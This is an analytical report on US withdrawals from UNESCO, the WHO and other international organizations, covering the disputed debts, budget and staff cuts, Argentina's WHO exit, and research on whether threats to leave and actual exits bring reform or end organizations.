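The United States remains a member of UNESCO until the end of 2026, although the Congressional Research Service already lists it as having left. Cottiero and Haggard (2025) report in *Here We Go Again* that, after the withdrawal announcement, China's foreign ministry said the United States had not paid its arrears "for a long time" and that a major country should not behave this way.

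Palestine has been a member of UNESCO since November 2011, over American objections. In that time the United States stayed but could not pay under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and gave notice of withdrawal again in Trump's second term. Other members therefore have little reason to make a lasting concession to any one administration, because the next president may rejoin without one and a later president may leave despite it.

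UNESCO has also made it easy to come back. Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General in 2025, said that the United States "is and will always be welcome", according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*. This openness makes leaving less risky, since an administration knows that a successor can reverse the decision. But UNESCO also has less to fear from losing a member it expects to return, and can plan for the absence as temporary.

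The United States also loses few services by leaving, and the benefits it keeps give it no reason to stay. Azoulay warned that the exit might harm American communities seeking a place on the World Heritage List, as Connecticut Public (2025) reported. Yet the number of listed sites in the United States rose from 21 in early 2014 to 26 in July 2025, although the country had no vote in the General Conference for much of that time and was outside UNESCO for more than four years. World Heritage has its own treaty, and the United States took part in the programme during its first absence too.

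### What the 8% figure means

Azoulay said in July 2025 that UNESCO had expected the announcement and prepared for it. She said the United States now provided only 8% of the total budget, other contributions had offset the decline in American funding, and private donors had doubled their contributions since 2018. Cottiero and Haggard describe this as protection against "America risk".

The change is smaller than it looks beside the 22% that the United States used to pay, because that figure is a share of the regular budget alone. UNESCO's total budget also includes voluntary money. In 2012 assessed contributions came to $352.9 million and voluntary ones to $391 million, the first year in which the voluntary total was larger. The American dues for that year, about $79 million, would have made up

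79 / (352.9 + 391) = 10.6%

of the total. On a like-for-like basis, the American share has therefore fallen from about 11% to 8%. Emergency gifts raised the 2012 total, so the share before the crisis was probably somewhat higher.

The trend also began well before the Palestinian vote. UNESCO's budget for 1992–93 was $720 million, of which $445 million came from dues, so a member that paid 25% of dues would have supplied about 15% of the total. UNESCO reduced its exposure mostly by attracting other money over several decades, and the 2011 crisis added to that.

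Voluntary contributions protect UNESCO less than their total suggests, because the regular budget, funded by members' dues, pays for many of the offices that run donors' projects. Losing a large dues-payer can therefore disrupt projects that it never funded. Japan, for instance, paid for literacy classes for Afghan soldiers, but the offices that managed them depended on dues. If those offices had closed, Japan's gift could not have supported the classes in the same way.

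### New dependence on China

By 2020 China was the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget, partly because a member's exit automatically raises the shares of those that remain. When a member that pays 22% of the budget leaves, a country that paid 15% pays about 19% of what remains without spending more. Japan became the largest contributor in the same way after the first American exit, with 16% of the dues in 1990–91.

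China has also increased its voluntary contributions. It has paid for education projects in Africa that involve Chinese institutions, for heritage sites in China, and for work on the historic Silk Road that complements its foreign investment programme. Cottiero and Haggard argue that such projects can win contracts for Chinese companies and create links that are hard to undo. These contributions make up for American dues in UNESCO's accounts, but unlike dues, they let the donor choose which work to fund.

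They also argue that the contributions help China promote its own account of its history and treatment of minorities. In 2017 UNESCO approved the listing of the Hoh Xil plateau despite protests from Tibetan activists, who feared that Beijing would use conservation to justify moving nomads off the land. In February 2025 organizers removed a Uyghur linguist from the speakers' list of a UNESCO conference after he criticized China's treatment of Uyghurs.

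These cases are worrying, but they do not show that money decided the outcome. As a powerful member with many allies, China would have some influence whatever it paid. The United States had lost its General Conference vote four years before the Hoh Xil decision, so its absence from debates may have mattered as much as its unpaid dues.

China's position gives it the same leverage the United States once had, and UNESCO's newly varied donors protect it only partly. UNESCO could probably survive the loss of any one private donor. Losing China's contributions to the regular budget while the United States was also outside would be much harder to absorb, since the remaining members would have to replace both countries' contributions. Azoulay's successor, Khaled El-Enany, has meanwhile won approval to restructure UNESCO, and Egypt's prime minister praised him for it in September 2026, according to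 El Balad's *رئيس الوزراء*.

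## Leaving after a year's notice: the World Health Organization

The WHO coordinates the response to epidemics, issues health guidelines and gives technical help to poorer countries. The United States had paid no dues to UNESCO for seven years when it left in 2018, but it was still one of the WHO's largest funders when it gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020 and again in January 2025. Both notices therefore put a lot of money at risk. President Biden revoked the first before it took effect. The Trump administration declared the second withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026, but the other members have not accepted it.

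### The notice of 2020

In mid-April 2020, President Trump suspended US funding for the WHO and ordered a review of its performance, accusing it of favouring China and mishandling the COVID-19 outbreak. A month later he wrote to the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, that the United States would reconsider its membership unless the WHO made significant reforms. On 29 May, less than two weeks after the letter, he announced that he was ending the US relationship with the WHO.

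The WHO could hardly have met the demand in that time. Its member governments would have had to agree on any large reform, and its main decision-making body, the World Health Assembly, normally meets once a year.

The United States was behind on its dues before the dispute. At the end of January 2020, it owed $41.3 million and 40.0 million Swiss francs from earlier years, on top of its dues for 2020, according to WHO's *Statement of Account* (2020).

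Dujarric (2020), in *Note to Correspondents in answer to questions regarding the World Health Organization*, confirmed that the UN received formal notice of US withdrawal on 6 July 2020, effective a year later. Trump lost the presidential election four months into the notice period. The United States retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, Biden's first day in office, with more than five months still to run (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2021).

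The waiting period gave American voters a chance to reverse the first withdrawal before it took effect. They had no such chance in 2025, because Trump gave the second notice two days into a four-year term.

### The notice of 2025

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14155, which began the second withdrawal. He cited the WHO's handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform and the political influence of some of its members. The United States gave formal notice on 22 January, and *United States of America* (United Nations, 2025) gives the exit date as 22 January 2026.

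Just Security reports that the United States stopped paying both dues and voluntary contributions to the WHO when it gave notice. The WHO therefore lost the income immediately, although the withdrawal would not take effect for a year.

WHO officials had a plan for the missing dues within seventeen days. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) calls this the "78% model". The WHO works out each member's dues as usual, subtracts the American 22% from the total, and budgets for the remaining 78%. The organization has less to spend, but other members do not have to cover the American share, as they would if the WHO divided the same total among the remaining members.

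In his order, Trump also complained of "unfairly onerous payments" and wrote that China contributed nearly 90% less than the United States, according to Colorado Politics' *US officially leaves the World Health Organization* (2026). But China's dues for 2025 were only about a third lower, at $87.6 million compared with $130.3 million for the United States. The 90% figure is roughly right only if it includes voluntary US contributions.

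The gap between American and Chinese dues was also about to narrow. The UN General Assembly had adopted a new scale of assessments a month before Trump signed the order, and under it China's dues rise to $137.8 million in 2026. The American share of 22% would come to about $152 million.

### Whether the exit is valid

The 1948 resolution of Congress requires the United States to give a year's notice and to meet its obligations for the "current fiscal year". The United States gave the notice but did not meet those obligations. The State Department said it would make no payment before the withdrawal, and an administration official denied that the country had to pay, according to Fortune (2026).

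According to Just Security, payment is a condition of leaving, so the United States is still a member. Its best evidence is a Senate hearing of July 1947, where the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee said that withdrawal included an obligation to pay for the current year, "so that we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements". His remark shows that the senators saw the risk to the WHO's budget and meant to prevent it. It is less clear that they wanted non-payment to cancel the withdrawal rather than leave a debt. Tedros put that question to the member states in January 2026 instead of answering it himself.

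He also asked which year counts as current. It could be the year of the notice or the year the exit takes effect. The resolution also does not make clear whether older debts count. Because the United States has refused to pay anything, nobody has had to settle these questions.

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law at Georgetown University, argues that the United States joined the WHO through an act of Congress and needs another to leave.

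### Three figures for one debt

In January 2026, news organizations published different figures for what the United States owed the WHO. Fortune reported more than $133 million, Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026) reported about twice that, and Michigan Public (2026) reported $278 million.

The figures probably differ because the lowest, $133 million, leaves out the dues that the WHO bills in Swiss francs. The WHO's 2020 statement shows each year's American dues split about equally between dollars and francs. Just Security breaks the $133 million down into $65 million each for 2024 and 2025 and just over $3 million for 2023. But Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, puts the annual dues at $130.3 million, about twice $65 million.

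| Published debt | What it probably covers |
|---|---|
| Over $133 million | The dollar half of the dues for 2024 and 2025, plus a remainder from 2023 |
| $260.6 million | Both halves for 2024 and 2025 |
| $278 million | Both halves, with the francs converted at a later exchange rate |

The highest figure would fit if the francs had become about 13% more expensive in dollars:

$130.3 million + 1.13 × $130.3 million = $278 million.

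Half of the debt dates from 2024, under Biden, when the United States was following its usual practice of paying late.

Just Security puts the dues for 2026 at over $77 million, which is probably again only the half owed in dollars. The full bill would then be about $154 million. Depending on how one reads the 1948 resolution, a valid exit would cost between $130 million, for 2025 alone, and about $415 million, for 2024 through 2026.

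### What the member states decided in 2026

The WHO's 34-member Executive Board met in February 2026 and took no position on the American withdrawal. Only Israel commented on it, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026).

The WHO has a rule much like Article 19, and by May the United States had paid nothing for two years. That month a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed, by consensus and without debate, that the United States would lose its vote from May 2027 if it still had not paid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Nine developing countries faced the same penalty.

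Only a member can lose its vote in this way. Gian Luca Burci, formerly the WHO's chief lawyer, concludes that the WHO considers the United States a member until it pays. The Assembly reached that position without openly debating the withdrawal, and a standing WHO notice describes the American notification of withdrawal as "pending consideration".

The suspension matters little to the current administration because it does not want to vote. EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* notes that the 2026 Assembly was the first the United States had missed. But the 2027 Assembly will choose the next Director-General, and the administration has complained that none of the nine so far has been American.

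A later government that wanted to return would face a large debt. If the WHO keeps charging $154 million a year, the total will reach about $720 million by the end of 2028, more than the $619 million that Biden agreed to pay UNESCO. The WHO might settle for less. Seven Soviet-bloc countries announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving. The WHO listed them as inactive members and later let them return for a fraction of their unpaid dues.

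### Why losing earmarked money does more damage

The dispute over dues concerns the smaller part of US funding for the WHO. HHS, the US health department, says that in recent years the United States paid an average of $111 million a year in dues and gave about $570 million voluntarily. Neither the notice period nor the 1948 resolution requires the United States to keep making the voluntary contributions, which were 84% of the total.

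The United States provided $1.284 billion in 2022–23, about 18% of the WHO's budget. The Biden administration had planned to give $750.9 million for 2024–25, with $260.6 million in dues and $490.3 million in voluntary contributions. The WHO did not comment when Health Policy Watch asked how much of the voluntary money had arrived, so the exact loss for those years is uncertain.

When an organization loses 18% of its funding, some programmes can lose a much larger share than others. Suppose an organization spends 100, and one donor provides 18, of which 15 goes to two programmes that cost 30 together. If that donor leaves, those two programmes lose half their money. The others, which cost 70, lose at most 3, or about 4%. Managers could spread the loss more evenly by moving money between programmes, but only if the remaining donors allow it.

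The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found in 2025 that 91% of voluntary contributions to the WHO were "specified", the most restrictive category. Money given for one disease cannot pay the staff who work on another. In March 2025 WHO officials expected another $382 million in voluntary contributions for the 2024–25 budget, but $184 million of it was for polio eradication and emergencies and could not fill gaps in the base budget, which pays for the organization's regular health work.

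Experts quoted in Telegraph India's *US completes exit from WHO, leaving behind $130 million in unpaid dues* said polio eradication, maternal and child health work, and research on new viruses were most at risk.

### Cuts to the budget and staff

WHO officials originally proposed a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27. In February 2025, after the United States gave notice of its withdrawal, the Executive Board proposed $4.9 billion, according to VOV World. In May the World Health Assembly approved $4.2 billion, 21% below the original proposal.

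The American exit cannot account for the whole $1.1 billion cut. The United States had planned to give $750.9 million over the previous two years, and some of its money usually went to polio and emergencies, outside the base budget. Other governments were also reducing health aid. Tedros called it the greatest disruption to global health financing in history, according to Think Global Health, an online magazine.

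In January 2026 the WHO still had to find about $1 billion, or 24%, of its reduced budget for 2026–27.

The WHO planned to cut about a quarter of its regular workforce by June 2026. According to *WHO Board Weighs U.S. Withdrawal as Agency Seeks $1 Billion*, from the news aggregator Particle News, Tedros reported 1,241 layoffs and 1,162 other departures. Health Policy Watch reports that the WHO also halved its senior management.

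The Center for Global Development doubts that the WHO chose its cuts well. It acknowledges that officials ranked activities by priority, but argues that their decisions did not follow the ranking.

### Raising members' dues

The WHO began reducing its dependence on voluntary contributions before the second American notice. In 2022 the Assembly agreed to raise assessed contributions to half of the base budget by about 2030. The 2024–25 budget included a first increase of 20%. In May 2025, members approved a second 20% increase along with the smaller budget (WHO, 2025).

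The second increase met some resistance. In February, China's representative told the Board that China lacked clear information about how much more it would have to pay, according to another Health Policy Watch report. Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows WHO meetings, noticed discontent among other members.

The WHO's draft calculations show how much the increase brings in. Total dues rise from $574.1 million a year to $689.0 million. Without the American 22%, the additional income is

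0.78 × ($689.0 million − $574.1 million) = $89.6 million a year.

That replaces about 70% of the American dues, but much less of the total American contribution. Over two years it comes to $179 million, which is 24% of what the United States had planned to provide in 2024–25 and 14% of what it provided in 2022–23. Members had agreed to the plan in principle in 2022, so the WHO would probably have received this money even if the United States had stayed.

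The first increase raised dues by about $96 million a year. Around $75 million of that came from members other than the United States, or roughly $149 million over 2024–25, equal to 20% of the planned American total. The increase gave the WHO more flexible money before the crisis, but the organization had already built its 2024–25 budget around it.

The larger goal is still far off. If every member except the United States pays in full, dues will provide about $1.07 billion in 2026–27, or 26% of the base budget. The same dues would have covered only 20% of the original $5.3 billion budget, so part of the apparent progress comes from the WHO spending less. In 2025 the Center for Global Development put the share at 17%.

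Higher dues alone would not protect the WHO from another exit. If dues had covered half of a $5.3 billion budget, the United States would have owed 22% of that half, or $583 million over two years, more than twice the dues it left unpaid. However, the WHO can spend dues on any programme, so managers could have spread the loss. Tedros told the Board in February 2026 that he wanted a WHO that was "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*.

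The increase also makes the WHO more dependent on China. China's dues rise by $50.2 million in 2026, which is 56% of the additional money from all the remaining members. More than half of China's increase comes from its larger share in the new scale, and the rest from the 20% rise. China now owes about 26% of the WHO's budgeted dues. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China's voluntary donations remained low in 2025.

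### Could a concession have kept the United States in?

The US government says it left because the WHO would not change. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement from the CDC, the US public health agency, accuses the WHO of adopting no "meaningful reforms" after the pandemic to deal with political influence, weak governance or poor coordination.

WHO officials replied that they had strengthened the organization's work in response to several reviews of the pandemic and helped countries prepare for the next one. In 2025 the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty on responding to future pandemics. These changes are substantial, but they do not address the American charge that the WHO defers too much to China.

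Some of the criticism is fair. The WHO at one point advised people against wearing masks, and it took until 2024 to officially drop its claim that COVID-19 was not airborne. Peter Singer, a physician who used to advise Tedros, thinks its decisions during the pandemic contributed to a loss of trust, and wants its staff to challenge their own conclusions more. But the CDC also complains that China refused to hand over genetic sequences and information about laboratories in Wuhan. The WHO could have criticized China more sharply, but it had no power to make China release the data.

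Two of the American complaints are hard to address together. In a joint statement with Argentina, published by HHS, the United States objected to both the WHO's "disproportionate financial demands" and its growing reliance on voluntary contributions. An organization that wants to rely less on voluntary contributions has to charge higher dues or do less work. The WHO raised its dues and cut back its work in 2025, but the United States still left.

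Tedros said in February 2025 that he would welcome American suggestions for reform. Fletcher (2025) reports in *WHO Director General Appeals Once More to United States to 'Reconsider' Withdrawal* that he repeated his appeal at the end of the same Board meeting. According to Third World Network, the Board discussed changes that might persuade Washington to reconsider, but several members objected that this would call the WHO's independence into question. The administration's published reasons concerned past failures and did not include terms for staying.

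A cut in dues could not have matched what the United States saved by leaving. Free membership would have saved it about $130 million a year, while ending all support saved around $680 million. The United States could have made most of that saving while remaining a member, by stopping its voluntary contributions. But leaving also had political value. HHS presented it as a priority since 2020 and as keeping a promise to Americans, so a concession would have had to matter more to Trump than keeping that promise.

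The WHO therefore probably could not have kept the United States in during 2025, though this is uncertain because the two sides never negotiated over a specific offer. The 2020 threat is no better evidence that pressure works, because Trump abandoned the bargaining within two weeks and Biden reversed the withdrawal for his own reasons.

Washington did get a smaller WHO with fewer senior managers, which may please officials who considered it bureaucratic. The loss of money has also encouraged talk of wider reform. In May 2026 the Assembly started a process to redesign how international health organizations divide their work, with proposals due in 2027. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* mentions shrinking health budgets among the reasons. The governments that stayed will decide what the reform contains, as they did at UNESCO in the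 late 1980s.

### Bilateral agreements as a substitute

The United States plans to replace its work through the WHO with direct agreements. By January 2026 it had signed about 15, mostly with African countries and worth an estimated $16 billion, according to Fletcher. This total is not comparable to its annual WHO contributions, which were always far smaller. The agreements also follow the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which had run large health programmes of its own.

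Direct agreements can work well for aid such as medicines or clinics, as Lipscy's argument about competing donors suggests. But they are a poor substitute for disease surveillance, which is valuable because nearly every country reports. Fifteen agreements cover about 8% of the WHO's other members. Gostin points out that many new viruses first appear in China, and doubts that China, or countries facing high American tariffs, would sign. US officials said they already had health relationships with many countries and were working on direct data sharing, but gave few specifics. They admitted they had not resolved the loss of access to some foreign data.

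The United States may still get some of this information through the WHO. After the notice, CDC scientists took part in the 2025 meeting that chose the strains for the seasonal flu vaccine, and a senior health official told reporters that limited participation might continue in 2026. A former funder loses less by leaving if it can still attend such meetings. But shutting the United States out would deprive other members of American laboratory data and expertise, so the WHO has little reason to exclude it as a warning to others.

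### Argentina's exit

Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would follow the United States out of the WHO, and gave notice on 17 March. It had much less financial influence than the United States. Its 2025 dues were $4.1 million, 0.7% of the total, and were set to fall to $3.4 million under the new scale.

Argentina's legal case was also weaker, because only the United States had reserved a right to leave. It relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal from some treaties that have no exit clause. Tedros advised the member states to reject the argument. The Executive Board nevertheless sent the Assembly a draft, proposed by Argentina and co-sponsored by Israel, that would have acknowledged the exit, according to Think Global Health.

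Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*, describes a day of bargaining in May between Paraguay, which wanted the Assembly to recognize Argentina's exit, and a group led by Norway, which wanted to leave the matter vague. The final text took note of Argentina's notification and declared that no further action was "desirable" for now. Argentina can treat itself as having left, while the other members avoid creating a right to withdraw that more countries could use. Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw* reports that Israel had told the Board in February that it also faced public pressure to leave.

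Argentina is better placed outside the WHO than most countries would be because it is staying in the Pan American Health Organization, which serves as the WHO's regional office but has its own budget and membership. Argentina can still buy cheap vaccines through that organization's shared purchasing fund. It mainly gives up its part in writing global health rules.

The arrangement has already caused confusion. In early 2026 a cruise ship that had left an Argentine port reported several cases of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. Think Global Health found it unclear whether Argentina should report the outbreak to the regional organization or the WHO, and whether the WHO's emergency procedures still applied.

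## How often threats and exits bring change

The United States pays more than most members of the organizations it joins, and it often changes its policy toward them when a new president takes office, so its record at UNESCO and the WHO may be unusual. Over the past century, governments have threatened to leave international organizations far more often than they have left, and between 40% and 50% of those that left came back. Few organizations collapsed because members left. It is harder to tell how often a threat or an exit led to reform. The clearest success, at the Universal Postal Union in 2019, involved a narrow demand that the other members could meet with a single decision.

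### How researchers count exits

The fullest record of exits is the dataset that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compiled for their book on the subject. It covers 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. They relied mainly on news reports, because organizations announce membership changes in different ways and have no common register. According to *Good to know exiting an international organization*, a Good Authority explainer by the two political scientists, 387 of the exits were withdrawals, in which a country chose to leave. The other 101 were suspensions, which other members imposed, mostly after coups, rigged elections or other attacks on democracy.

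The dataset includes an exit only if the organization has at least three member states, a founding treaty and its own secretariat. It therefore leaves out departures from the Paris climate agreement and the UN Human Rights Council. It also leaves out threats, and withdrawal notices that governments later revoked, such as the American notice to the WHO in 2020.

On this definition, withdrawals are rare. They average between three and four a year worldwide, and only 90 of the 534 organizations in the dataset have ever had one. The number has not risen over the past 10 to 15 years, although there are now more organizations to leave. Withdrawals clustered around the Second World War and in 1949 to 1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several global bodies. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), an interview about the book, the two researchers acknowledged that future exits may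 not follow the historical pattern.

### Threats that governments did not carry out

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that, by some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. That figure does not show how many threats worked. A government may drop a threat because it got what it wanted, because it was bluffing, or because it lost an election.

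Even when change follows a threat, the threat may not have caused it. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO, the Western military alliance, and other members then moved faster towards spending 2% of their national income on defence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count this as a successful threat. But the allies had adopted the 2% target in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, and many had their own reasons to spend more.

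A study of regional organizations suggests that governments follow through more often. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats to leave such organizations since 1945 and more than 50 exits. If every exit began with one of those threats, governments carried out roughly 40% of them, four times the share implied by the other estimate. But some governments probably left without a public threat, and researchers may differ on whether to count a repeated threat more than once, so neither percentage reliably predicts what a government will do next.

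Both counts also miss threats that succeeded in private. If a finance minister tells an organization's director that his country may leave, and the director quietly changes the budget, no newspaper reports a threat. Concessions that members make to head off a threat go unrecorded too. The public record therefore probably understates how much influence a member gains from being able to leave.

Governments also choose when to make threats. A government that expects a refusal and does not want to leave has good reason to keep quiet, since a failed bluff would make its next threat less believable. The threats on record therefore come disproportionately from governments that expected to win or were willing to leave. Even if someone could measure the success rate of these threats precisely, another government could not use it to predict how its own threat would fare.

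### When regional organizations changed

In case studies of regional organizations, Panke and colleagues found that threats and exits had more influence on institutional change when they created more serious problems. Whether change came, and in which direction, also depended on outside events that created an opening for it and on how power and preferences were distributed among the members. Panke and colleagues describe the case studies as exploratory, so these conditions are better treated as hypotheses than used to predict the outcome of a particular threat.

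In many of the cases, other members responded by strengthening the organization, which is evidence of resilience. But a government that leaves because an organization has too much power has achieved little if the remaining members then give the organization more. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, public support for integration rose in other member states.

The International Whaling Commission's history shows why other members' preferences matter when a country threatens to leave. In 1959 several whaling countries threatened to leave over catch quotas. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan stayed. The Netherlands left but returned in 1962 after further reforms. In 1982 the commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling, and Japan spent decades trying to have it lifted before announcing in 2018 that it would leave. Members could compromise in 1959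 because they disagreed about the size of quotas, but by 2018 Japan was asking countries that opposed commercial whaling to allow it.

### Who comes back, and what they won

A 2024 article on organizational survival estimates that countries return after 40% of withdrawals, while later work by the same researchers puts the figure at about half. The time away varies widely. Indonesia left the International Monetary Fund in 1965 and returned in 1967, but Poland, which left in 1950 under Soviet pressure, stayed out until 1986.

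The 2024 article lists six organizations that the United States left and rejoined. Counted from the announcement of withdrawal, the absences were:

| Organization | Announced | Returned | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
| Interpol | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibitions Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
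| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |

The median is 14 years, so an organization that expects a large contributor to return may have to manage without it for several budget periods.

A country's return does not prove that the organization made concessions. South Africa left the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s, when other members were trying to punish it for apartheid. It rejoined in 1993, and the organization had no need to change because apartheid was ending.

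Good Authority reports that two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, but that exit alone rarely leads to deep reform. It gives no percentage for how often reform follows. Such a figure would be hard to interpret because it would depend on whether a smaller budget counts as a reform or simply as the result of losing money.

The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in poorer countries, illustrates the difficulty. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave, complaining that UNIDO was ineffective and duplicated other agencies' work. It left at the end of 1996, and UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and reorganized, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of those reforms. Denmark and Switzerland promised substantial extra money. The United States had apparently got the changes it wanted, but it did not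 rejoin.

The reforms did not keep the others in permanently either. Britain left UNIDO in 2012, and eight more countries, including France and Denmark, had left by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one country's exit does not usually lead others to leave, but is more likely to when that country is economically or politically powerful. They add that several countries may leave around the same time because they share a complaint, so the later exits were not necessarily responses to Britain's.

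### What leaving costs the country that leaves

Countries that leave tend to suffer damage to their reputation, but their material losses are often small. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, find limited material losses on average among countries that left economic organizations, the largest group in their data. They had expected this because governments tend to leave when they have little to lose, because they can find substitutes for what the organization provided, and because some gain from being free of its rules. Since the average comes mostly from countries that could expect to lose little, it does not show that a country could leave an organization it depends on without losing much more.

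Exit can also make future cooperation harder. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt studied treaties rather than organizations, using every multilateral treaty registered with the United Nations from 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally only 572 times. For the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, he compared how often the treaty's other members ratified later agreements with that state and how often non-members did.

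Over the seven years after an exit, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the state that had left. Non-members did not change their behaviour in a similar way. The drop was larger when the exit drew more public attention. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on unrelated subjects, while exits from human rights and environmental treaties did not.

Schmidt attributes the difference between members and non-members to their experience of the withdrawal. A fellow member loses a commitment it relied on and often has to defend the treaty in public, while an outsider only reads about the withdrawal. If the same reasoning applies to organizations, leaving one with nearly universal membership, such as the WHO, would offend almost every government. But a 7.9% reduction is modest, and a government that wants fewer international agreements may not mind it.

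### Do exits kill organizations?

Members considering a concession also need to know whether the organization could survive a refusal. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organization as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat, unless another organization replaced or absorbed it. By that definition, 136 of the organizations, about a quarter, died.

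They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares each organization that dies with those that survived to the same age and estimates how much a given factor multiplies the risk of death. The main analysis covers the 485 organizations with complete data, and adjusts for their size, region, purpose and the two world wars. Converting the published coefficients into multiples of the risk gives these results:

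| Exit in the previous year | Estimated risk of death compared with no such exit | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 times |
| Each additional member leaving | 1.3 times | 0.7 to 2.5 times |
| A founding member | 5.3 times | 1.4 to about 20 times |
| An economically powerful member | Close to zero | Not meaningful |

The first two results are not statistically significant, so the study finds no clear evidence that ordinary exits lead to an organization's end. But the ranges are wide, and the data are compatible both with an ordinary exit making no difference and with it multiplying the risk several times.

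An earlier version of the research, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that an organization's risk of death was about three times as high when a third of its members left as when few or none did. The later article dropped two small organizations, the G3 and the Central Treaty Organization, because a withdrawal from such a small body can be the same event as its death. Three-quarters of the Central Treaty Organization's members left in 1979, by far the largest share in the data. Dropping these two cases probably explains much of why the effect disappeared.

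The founding-member result is statistically significant, but it may reflect organizations that were already failing. The International Tin Council, which tried to keep tin prices up, lost the United States and Brazil in 1982 when they declined to sign its new treaty. New technology had already reduced demand for tin, and producers outside the council were flooding the market. By 1985 the council could no longer support the price, and American membership was very unlikely to have saved it from closing in 1990.

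Most surprisingly, organizations seem safer after an economically powerful member leaves. The earlier paper reported the same for regional hegemons, the dominant economies of each region, such as Brazil, Germany and the United States. It suggested that losing a powerful member prompts reform or makes it easier for the remaining members to agree.

This evidence is weaker than the near-zero estimate implies. The earlier paper found exits by regional hegemons in 39 organization-years, and none of those organizations died in the same year. But only about 0.7% of organizations die in any given year, so finding no deaths among 39 is unremarkable when one would expect about 0.3 even if the exits had no effect. The 2024 article has 100 exits by powerful states, which raises the expected number to only about 0.7.

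Of the 51 organizations that lost an economically powerful member, five (about 10%) eventually died, compared with a quarter of all organizations. Part of that gap may arise because powerful states tend to belong to large organizations, which are less likely to die anyway, and because organizations that last longer have more time to lose a powerful member.

The researchers also find that organizations are more likely to survive when the departing state returns. They suggest that renegotiation and return can make an organization stronger. But a state can rejoin only an organization that still exists, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether return helps organizations survive.

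The International Bauxite Association is a better warning for an organization that depends on one member. Australia produced 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore that yields aluminium, and the association had little market power without Australia. Australia announced its exit in 1991, and the association had closed by 1997. An association of producers cannot make up for the loss of a member's mines the way a general-purpose organization can make up for lost dues, by replacing the money or cutting its work.

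Survival is also a low standard. In the model, an organization that loses a quarter of its budget and most of its programmes counts the same as one that loses nothing, as long as both keep a secretariat and continue to meet.

### The Universal Postal Union, 2018 to 2019

The American notice of withdrawal from the Universal Postal Union succeeded within a year. The Union, a UN agency with 192 members, sets the rules for international mail. When a parcel crosses a border, the sender's postal service pays the service that delivers it. The Union's members set those payments, and their rates for small packages favoured countries they classed as developing, including China. American officials complained that a seller in China could sometimes send a small parcel to an American customer for less than an American seller paid to post one across the country.

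In October 2018 the Trump administration gave the required year's notice of withdrawal from the Universal Postal Union. It wanted the right to set its own charges for delivering incoming packages, and said it would cancel the notice if negotiations solved the problem. It also prepared to set its own rates and make separate agreements with other countries' postal services if the talks failed.

That alternative was credible because the US Postal Service controlled delivery to American addresses. Foreign postal services would still have needed its cooperation if the United States had left, and their governments would have had to negotiate for it one by one. The United States also risked some mail delays while new agreements were negotiated, but it could plausibly expect the other countries to sign them.

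The members held a special congress in Geneva in September 2019, about three weeks before the exit would have taken effect. They agreed to let the United States set its own rates from July 2020. Other countries that received large volumes of mail could phase in their own rates from 2021. The United States stayed and promised the Union 40 million Swiss francs over five years.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas treat the case as a successful use of withdrawal to negotiate lower costs, and their earlier paper attributes the cancelled exit to the reforms made during the waiting period. It is easier to attribute the change to the threat here than in most cases, because the demand came first, the deadline forced a decision, and the members granted what the administration had asked for. As in the UN deal of 2000, the United States asked for a specific financial change that the other members could adopt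 at one meeting. Some of them also gained because the settlement let them raise their own charges.

The United States left the International Labour Organization, which sets standards for working conditions, in an earlier dispute over broader complaints that no single vote could settle. When it gave two years' notice in November 1975, it objected to the organization's growing involvement in political disputes, its selective criticism of human rights abuses, and the role of worker and employer delegates from communist countries whom it did not consider independent of their governments. The United States, which supplied a quarter of the budget, left in November 1977. It returned in February 1980 after President Jimmy Carter's administration decided that the organization had improved enough.

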